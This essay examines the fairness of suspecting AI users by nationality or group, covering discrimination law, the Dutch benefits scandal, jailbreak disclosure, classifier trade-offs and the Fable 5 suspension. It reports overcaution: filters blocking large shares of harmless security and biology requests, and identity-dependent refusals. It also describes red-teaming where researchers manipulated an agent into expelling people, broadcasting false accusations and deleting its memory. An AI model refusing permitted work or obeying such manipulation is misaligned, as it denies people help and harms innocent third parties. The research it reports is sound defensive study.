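Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), explains the difference by what causes the evidence. If the guard saw the defendant climb the fence, the climbing caused the testimony. The figures for the crowd have no such connection to this defendant. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that if the defendant had paid, the guard would probably not have testified, but the crowd figures would have been practically the same. They think this matters to the law largely because of incentives, since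 people would have little reason to buy a ticket if courts punished them for the crowd they sat in.

Like the crowd figures, a passport doesn't show what a particular user has done. The user in New Zealand would have the same passport after a year of writing malware as after a year of planning meals. If Anthropic banned people for their nationality, they would have no reason to follow its rules and some reason to borrow a friend's account.

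Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, gives the best-known defense of generalization in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that evidence that seems to be about one individual is statistical too. A court believes a guard who had a clear view because such guards are usually right. An operator that bans an account for asking about ransomware relies on what people who ask such things usually want. In his view, nobody can decide anything without generalizing, and a rule that is wrong in some cases may still do better than officials who try to judge every case separately. One of his examples is a compulsory retirement age for airline pilots, which grounds many who could still fly safely.

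But Schauer doesn't defend using every accurate generalization. People tend to give race and ethnicity more weight than the statistics support, and relying on such traits can reinforce the low standing of groups that others already treat badly. Schauer therefore thinks a society can have good reason to ignore these traits even where they have some predictive value, and to accept less accurate judgments as a result.

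Schauer seems right that no sharp line separates individual evidence from statistics, but that doesn't make all statistics equally good grounds for suspicion. Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) offers a more workable version of the demand to treat people as individuals. His version allows generalizations but requires giving reasonable weight to the choices a person has made. An operator can do this fairly easily because it has a record of each user's requests. Two years of unremarkable requests give it much more information about a user than their nationality does.

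### When a mistake would wrong someone

Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong the person it is about even when the statistics support it. In one example, a waiter knows that Black diners at the restaurant tip less on average, and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. The diner has a complaint against the waiter even if the prediction is correct. On this view, which philosophers call *moral encroachment*, the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence a person needs to justify it.

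Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) distinguishes assigning a probability to a claim from *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted in further reasoning. A person may correctly judge a claim 80% likely and still not be entitled to ignore the 20% chance that it is false. Bolinger is especially concerned with errors that accumulate against the same group when many people rely on the same stereotype.

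Suppose ten companies each wrongly restrict 5% of innocent people of one nationality and 0.5% of everyone else. If the mistakes are independent, an innocent person of that nationality has about a 40% chance of being wrongly restricted at least once, compared with about 5% for other people. If all ten companies copy one list, fewer people are wrongly restricted, but those who are may lose access to all ten services at once. No company could discover either pattern by counting only its own mistakes.

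Some philosophers reject moral encroachment. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence, not on the moral harm an error would do. Many beliefs about individuals are objectionable because their holders have misread the evidence, for instance by overlooking other things they know about the person. The dispute matters less to an operator than it seems to, because an operator can act without *believing* that a user is hostile, and both sides can agree that the harm of a wrongful accusation counts against acting.

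The threshold formula can include the harm of a notice that labels an innocent person an abuser. If the notice adds 150 to C, the harm of a mistaken ban, the threshold for a ban against ordinary abuse rises from 50% to 80%. An operator that can ban someone without accusing them can therefore justify the ban on weaker evidence.

### Protecting people without blaming anyone

The gatecrasher example is about liability, and a protective measure doesn't need quite the same justification. The organizers could put guards on the fence at the next rodeo and check everybody's wristband, even though half the crowd had paid at the last one. Health authorities can quarantine a ship's passengers after one falls ill without claiming that the others did anything wrong. Joel Feinberg's *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) explains part of the difference. Punishment expresses condemnation as well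 as making someone worse off, so it is unjust to punish a person who hasn't earned the condemnation, whereas a precaution need not condemn anyone.

An operator can't get this advantage just by calling a ban a precaution. In the notices that users posted, Anthropic accused them of violating the usage policy. If it was only unsure where they lived, it could have asked for proof of residence and refunded the subscriptions of those who had none.

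Calling a restriction a precaution also doesn't remove the burden on the people it affects. A quarantine is easier to accept because it ends, it applies to people based on their exposure to a disease, and no milder measure would stop the infection. A permanent ban by nationality would have none of these features. An operator may reasonably ask for one more piece of evidence about location or ownership because of someone's nationality, but shouldn't require less evidence before calling that person hostile.

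### What the law forbids

Courts have long had to decide when suspicion of one person justifies suspicion of people nearby. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The US Supreme Court ruled the search of Ybarra unconstitutional because "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" doesn't give police probable cause to search someone.

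In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court reached the opposite result. Police found cocaine and a roll of cash in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Court allowed the arrest of one because any or all of them could have been involved. People who ride together in a small car are more likely to be acting together than people who drink in the same bar. Groups of users differ in much the same way, since hostile users cluster strongly in some groups and not in others. Neither case binds a private AI company, because the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches limits only the government.

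Discrimination law applies to private companies, but it often treats nationality differently from ethnicity. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, but expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A company can still break the law by using a stand-in for ethnicity, such as neighborhood. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had responded to tampering by mounting every electricity meter in a mostly Roma district six or seven meters above the ground, too high for customers to read. In other districts it mounted them at eye level. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this could be unlawful discrimination, and that even a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could complain. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, which had to consider whether the company could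 have stopped the tampering in a less burdensome and stigmatizing way.

Other laws cover nationality directly. The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation (2018) stops traders from applying different conditions of access to many online services because of a customer's nationality or residence within the EU. It covers customers of any nationality who live in an EU country, so a Russian in Berlin would seem to have some protection unless another law required the restriction. New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits service providers from discriminating by national origin, which it defines to include citizenship. If Anthropic suspended the New Zealand user for having a Russian passport, that user might have a legal claim, though suing a foreign company over a chatbot subscription would rarely be worth the trouble.

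US federal law offers less protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in "public accommodations" such as hotels and restaurants, but courts have been reluctant to apply this to purely online services. An older statute, Section 1981, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it also stops private companies from discriminating against noncitizens. California's civil rights law goes further, covering businesses generally and listing citizenship and immigration status as protected traits.

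The EU's AI Act bans statistical suspicion only narrowly. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has forbidden using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a *criminal offense*, if the assessment rests *solely* on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality as an example of such a characteristic. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It probably also doesn't cover an operator that predicts whether a user will break its terms of service, or one that combines nationality with the user's actual requests.

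### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits they weren't entitled to. Under political pressure to stop fraud, the Dutch tax authority looked for organized abuse and used a computer model to score the risk that an application for childcare benefits was wrong. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores.

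After a report of possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the authority searched for every applicant with that nationality, about 6,000 people. Even if all the original suspects were guilty, they made up only 2% to 2.5% of the group, barely enough to justify an extra check under the invented costs used earlier. In another case, the authority suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to families who used it. In 2017, the national ombudsman found its treatment of 232 of these families disproportionately harsh.

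A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force parents to repay a whole year's benefits, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018, the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it didn't need.

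A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. By 2025, the state had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Nationality was only one cause of the harm. The repayment rules were extremely harsh for everyone caught under them, including many parents with no foreign background, and it isn't known how many families were investigated because of the citizenship indicator. With milder measures, the same biased model would have done much less damage. But the indicator put noncitizens at greater risk of ruin, and officials who saw only a high score couldn't discount the indicator's effect.

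Removing nationality from a model doesn't necessarily prevent discrimination. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, but not nationality or ethnic background. It still singled out students with a non-European migration background far more often than others. The government apologized in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. An AI operator that never records nationality could produce the same pattern by using language, payment method or the country code of a phone number. It would find out only by comparing how often it wrongly restricts people from different groups.

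## Must everyone bear the cost of one person's jailbreak?

An operator that discovers a new jailbreak can update its filters to detect the method and apply them to every user, without judging anyone by nationality, employer or network. The honest users affected are then those whose requests resemble the attack.

As with the exam story, banning the person who found the jailbreak doesn't stop others from copying it. The finder may also be a researcher who was testing the model and reported the problem. Copying is most dangerous with a *universal jailbreak*, which gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behavior.

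### From a report to a new filter

The operator first has to hear about the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to apply to a program and sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher who gets no answer may post the method publicly, which makes it far easier to copy.

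Google doesn't think disclosure programs suit jailbreaks, because it believes fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point out that some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The developer takes an attack it has observed and uses a language model to write many variants, each with a different harmful aim. It retrains its classifier on a mix of these variants and harmless requests. It then chooses the score at which the classifier will block a request, tests the classifier and deploys it for all users.

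In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six known jailbreak strategies. They observed one successful example of each and generated 1,000 attempted variants per strategy. Of the five defenses they compared, retraining the classifier that screened incoming requests worked best. It cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the strategies that it had not seen. When the researchers retrained the classifier without the variants, about 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when they used all of them.

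Some of the simpler defenses, such as text-matching rules, worked well against the original strategies but much less well against altered ones. Attackers who know how a defense works might also design around it, which the experiment didn't test. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the operator learns from attacks that have already succeeded.

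After retraining the classifier, the operator must choose a refusal threshold. Peng and colleagues set it so that the new classifier would refuse about as many requests as the old one, and refusals of ordinary requests barely rose. An operator could instead set it to catch nearly every instance of the new attack and accept more false refusals.

The measured rate of wrongly blocked requests also depends on whose requests the developer tests. Peng and colleagues used real requests to ChatGPT, after automated tools had removed inappropriate content. This filtering probably left few of the honest but alarming requests that a security tester or a toxicologist might send.

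### How good have the filters become?

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described filters that learn from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write thousands of example requests and answers, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and the filters train on these. When a new attack appears, the developer can revise the list and retrain the filters.

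Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block jailbreaks by trying 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. It counted 339 participants who got the system to answer at least one of eight forbidden questions, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In real use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them before the sixth day, when a participant first got answers to all eight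 questions.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic reports that testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. These tests differed from the earlier ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 4.4%.

Such a low rate is encouraging, but these classifiers screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone discusses with a chatbot. A filter that blocks only 0.05% of requests overall could still block a large share of a chemist's requests.

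Attackers have improved too. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS observes that defenders often have to overcorrect against such powerful attacks and catch harmless requests too.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

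Anthropic deliberately set a large safety margin around Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and most dangerous ones score above 80. An attacker who disguises a request so that its score drops from 90 to 75 will get an answer if the classifier blocks only scores above 80, but not if it blocks everything above 50. Most requests that score between 50 and 80 are harmless, but the operator blocks them so that an attacker needs a much better disguise.

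Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
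| Benign | Debugging; analyzing logs; fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

"Dual use" means attackers and defenders need the same ability. Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk activities are part of security professionals' everyday work.

The margin annoyed people from the start. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users could see when a cybersecurity classifier had blocked them, but Anthropic had planned to weaken some answers about AI development without telling anyone. It gave up the secrecy after a day of criticism.

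Fable 5's defenses also burden users whom the classifiers never flag. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company introduced safeguards for businesses that it says protect data as well as keeping none would, while still letting it police misuse.

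### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work and relied on the classifiers to make Fable 5 safe for everyone else.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior US officials about Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made the model give restricted information about cyberattacks, according to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

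On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

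The order restricted access by nationality to deal with a jailbreak that people of any nationality could use. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply it only to non-Americans, any American could still have used the jailbreak, while a nurse in Toronto would have lost a model she used to plan meals. Anthropic couldn't apply it that precisely, so Americans lost access too.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson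 said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

White House adviser David Sacks said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and just asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

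In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

The legal basis didn't fit the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his letter restricted foreign nationals of every country. Lutnick also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published asked the department for the factual basis of its finding.

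Anthropic's own tests suggested that the jailbreak gave an attacker very little. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

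Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim about weaker models is specific and others could check it. The government's claim that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities would be much more serious if true, but officials made it anonymously and published no evidence. Based on what is public, Anthropic's account is more convincing.

If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could use one of the weaker models. If the officials were right, some immediate restriction made sense, but Anthropic could perhaps have sent every security-related request to a weaker model while it worked on a fix. Security workers would have lost Fable 5 for a few weeks, but people who used it to write letters or analyze sales figures could have kept it.

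The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, it allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, after reviewing the risk that the model would end up in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Was the fix worth its cost?

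Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often, so outsiders can't measure how much the fix burdens legitimate users.

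When the classifier blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. By the company's own account, attackers can therefore get almost everything the new classifier blocks from the fallback model. The classifier may still have been worthwhile, because it helped end a suspension that affected everybody, and the same training may stop more dangerous variants. But its direct safety benefit would be large only if the officials were right about what the jailbreak could unlock.

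Disputes like this one led Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to draft the severity scale mentioned earlier. Besides breadth and discoverability, it scores *capability gain*, how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, and *ease of weaponization*, how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. The four scores together determine the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity.

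If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 or close to it, while a jailbreak that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 would be rated near the top. So the scale couldn't have resolved the disagreement by itself, but it would have directed attention to whether an attacker could do the same thing with another model, which can be tested.

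Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want an independent organization to do the grading, because developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate them. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. CNAS also proposes a similar scale that accounts for whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout an AI agent's long task. The government would then match its response to the risk, from a patch for the least serious cases to cutting off public access for the worst.

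Neither scale measures how much a fix would burden innocent users. Two jailbreaks could be equally severe, with one relying on a strange format that no honest person uses and the other on wording that programmers use every day. An operator can block the first while disrupting almost no honest users, but should think much harder about how to block the second.

### The biology update

Fable 5's biology filter was even broader than its cybersecurity filter. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more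 precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now get Fable 5's help understanding lab results or symptoms, and clinicians could use it for more of their work.

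If there were 1,000 fallbacks a day before the update, there would be about 150 after it. Most of the other 850 must have been requests that Anthropic was willing to answer once it could recognize them. So the old filter had mostly been blocking people such as patients and students from the best available model, though they still got an answer from a weaker one.

Even after the update, Fable 5 sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their research. A better classifier can tell a worried patient from a weapon builder fairly easily, but a virologist may ask the same questions as a weapon builder. Helping the virologist requires information about who is asking, which Anthropic's checks on professionals can provide.

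### Five hundred harmless requests for every attack

Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of attacks but also 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests, or roughly 500 for every attack blocked (a precision of about 0.2%). If it blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, that ratio would fall to about 50 for every attack.

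The mistaken blocks would fall unevenly. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests come from security workers, and 90% of the mistaken blocks fall on them because their requests sound most like attacks. The filter would then block 45,000 of their 100,000 requests, or 45%, but only 0.05% of everyone else's. A security worker who sends 20 requests a day would lose about nine of them. Another user with the same volume would lose one about every 100 days, and might reasonably think the filter works perfectly. An operator that looks only at the overall rate of 0.5% would miss this difference.

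Averages can also understate how many harmless requests an update blocks for each extra attack it stops. Suppose an update raises the share of attacks a filter catches from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests it flags from 0.3% to 0.5%. In ten million requests that include 100 attacks, the update stops four more attacks and blocks 20,000 more harmless requests. That is 5,000 harmless requests for each additional attack, about ten times the average for the updated filter as a whole. An operator deciding whether to release the update should use the higher figure, since it can keep the old filter if the extra protection doesn't justify the extra blocking.

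If a filter blocks 500 harmless requests for every attack it stops, and each mistaken block wastes five minutes, innocent users lose about 42 hours per attack stopped. Most of those attacks would probably have caused no harm anyway. If one in 1,000 would have done serious damage, preventing one such disaster takes 42,000 hours of users' time, or about 21 years of full-time work. That is far too much time to spend preventing a spam campaign, but it would be reasonable for preventing an attack that shut down a region's hospitals for a week, and very little for preventing a pandemic.

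As with a ban, though, only the harm that the filter prevents counts. The attacker may get the same answer from another model or keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. So the operator still needs to act against accounts that repeatedly set off the filter. An honest security worker will set it off repeatedly too, so the number of blocked requests can justify a closer look at an account but not a ban.

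An answer from a slightly weaker model is a minor loss for most people. The loss is larger for someone who needs the stronger model's abilities, and it grows if the filter blocks that person every day for a year.

By these standards, Anthropic had a good case for its biology filter at launch. The possible harm was enormous, and Fable 5 offered help that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Most users who lost an answer from Fable 5 got one from a capable model instead, and Anthropic narrowed the filter within two months. The case for the extra blocks on coding after the Amazon report is weaker, unless the jailbreak was more dangerous than Anthropic's tests suggest. Programmers are losing answers from Fable 5 because of blocks meant to stop a technique that, as far as anyone has shown publicly, gave attackers nothing new.

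## How far should an AI agent's security response reach after one person attacks it?

A filter applies one rule to every request. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or closing an account, may also treat some users differently from others. After one person attacks it, the agent could act against people nobody has reported because it infers something from who they seem to be, because it reads an old note about somebody else, or because its developer trains it on conversations that a filter flagged.

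### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Early evidence that refusals vary with the user's identity comes from GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2024. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had the model write short biographies of imaginary users, including women, teenagers, conservatives and fans of every team in the National Football League. They began each conversation with a biography, then made a sensitive request, such as asking how people cheat on tests. They used only requests that the model refused for some users and not others.

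Across more than 225,000 requests, the model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans. The gap was 5% for forbidden information, 7% for right-leaning political requests and 10% for left-leaning ones. The model also withheld forbidden information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups. Some of this may be noise, because refusal rates on those requests could also differ significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnicity. The largest gaps were political and look more like flattery than suspicion. The model refused right-leaning requests from 76% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

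Newer models may be less sensitive to identity. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested 16 open models with 15 identities, though they told the model to adopt each identity instead of attributing it to the user. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Gemma models got worse between generations, but the researchers conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of identity.

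Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. The other model, Qwen, never refused. Almost 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The other 38 were outright refusals, and self-described white users got more of these than any other group. Haq and Saldías also report that writing in a dialect nearly eliminated refusals. But users who wrote in African American English without stating their race got 116 evasions, and users who wrote in standard English without a biography got 95. Leaving out the biography seems to have mattered more than the dialect.

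Agents show a similar effect. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents 176 tasks in harmless and harmful versions. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks when given no information about the user, 38.1% when given a bland biography about work and hobbies, and 46.0% when the biography also included "I have a mental health condition." More than half of the increase came from the bland biography. Across models, the additional effect of disclosing a mental health condition was modest and often not statistically reliable.

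A refusal like this may be meant to protect the user. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safeguard designed to take the user's profile into account. In one example, it refuses to help an anxious, impulsive user resign from a job, but might help someone more stable. Although this refusal isn't based on suspicion, the user still loses help because of a trait.

Occupation matters more for security, since a professional's requests can look just like an attacker's. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) added explanations to cybersecurity requests, such as that the user worked on a security team or was testing a client's network. Three of the five models barely changed their responses. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with fewer safe requests, 37.0% to 50.7% depending on the explanation, compared with 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, so an attacker could gain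 by falsely claiming such a job.

In the main test, the providers' filters produced 99.5% of the refusals by commercial models. An operator that wants to know why one group gets more refusals may therefore need to examine the filter before the model. Refusals can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and it switched to open models.

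None of these experiments had one user attack a model before a similar user arrived. They show that identity can affect refusals, but not that one person's attack makes a model more suspicious of others. If two conversations share no memory and the developer hasn't changed the model or its filters between them, a Chargers fan's attack on Monday can't affect how the model treats another Chargers fan on Tuesday.

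### What an agent remembers about other people

An agent's memory can let one person's manipulation affect how it treats others. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to manipulate agents that had email, chat accounts and permanent storage. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" for its chat server and store a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a list of banned members with alleged offenses such as violence, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce the list.

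In a later test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and accused a named person of planning serious violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on a social network for AI agents. Within minutes, people were asking about the message.

A justified suspicion was easier to lose. Ash recognized an impostor who had taken its owner's display name, because the impostor's account ID hadn't changed. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and got Ash to delete its memory files. These are individual cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

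Memory software can also make a weak claim sound certain. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that condense conversations into stored facts. Both turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted into a definite statement that she was an administrator. In a test with one product, agents then granted every request that the false status would have allowed. Marking the fact "unverified" helped only partly. Telling agents to distrust their memory made them refer every decision to somebody else, even when the memory was right. Agents that could also check a reliable staff directory made no mistakes.

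Kwon measured false trust, and false suspicion may behave differently. But the same process could plausibly turn "Alice may have forwarded a bad file" into "Alice sends malware". Keeping the original wording would reduce the risk from honest mistakes, though an attacker can still write a confident lie.

When several users share an agent, it can also attribute one user's facts to another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it with login details for 99 simulated users. Searches of a shared memory returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, but the agents rarely used it. When the memory lacked the user's own login and presented a stranger's as the user's, though, each of seven agents acted in the stranger's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

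Naming the owner in each note cut this misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. A note that reads "attempted fraud, refuse refunds" probably needs a named owner just as much, and the system should take the name from a verified login instead of the conversation. Keeping users' records separate is safer still. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which giving each user a separate store blocked leaks between users, as did checking who owned a record before the agent could read it.

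### What a model might learn from flagged conversations

Defenses can also spread to similar users through training, though more slowly. Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 hostile conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Of the hostile conversations, 300 come from one gang whose members write in the same unusual style, while only 30 of the harmless ones use that style. The style is ten times as common in the hostile examples, so the filter may learn to treat it as a warning sign. The developer could remove the difference by replacing 270 of the other harmless conversations with harmless ones in the gang's style.

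The closest evidence comes from research on dialect reviewed by Haq and Saldías. It found that detectors of harmful content disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, and that reward models, which score answers during training, tend to score text in that dialect lower. This shows that training can disadvantage a way of writing, but it doesn't show that training on conversations flagged after an attack has this effect. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the gang's conversations and one without, and comparing how often each refuses honest people who write in the gang's style.

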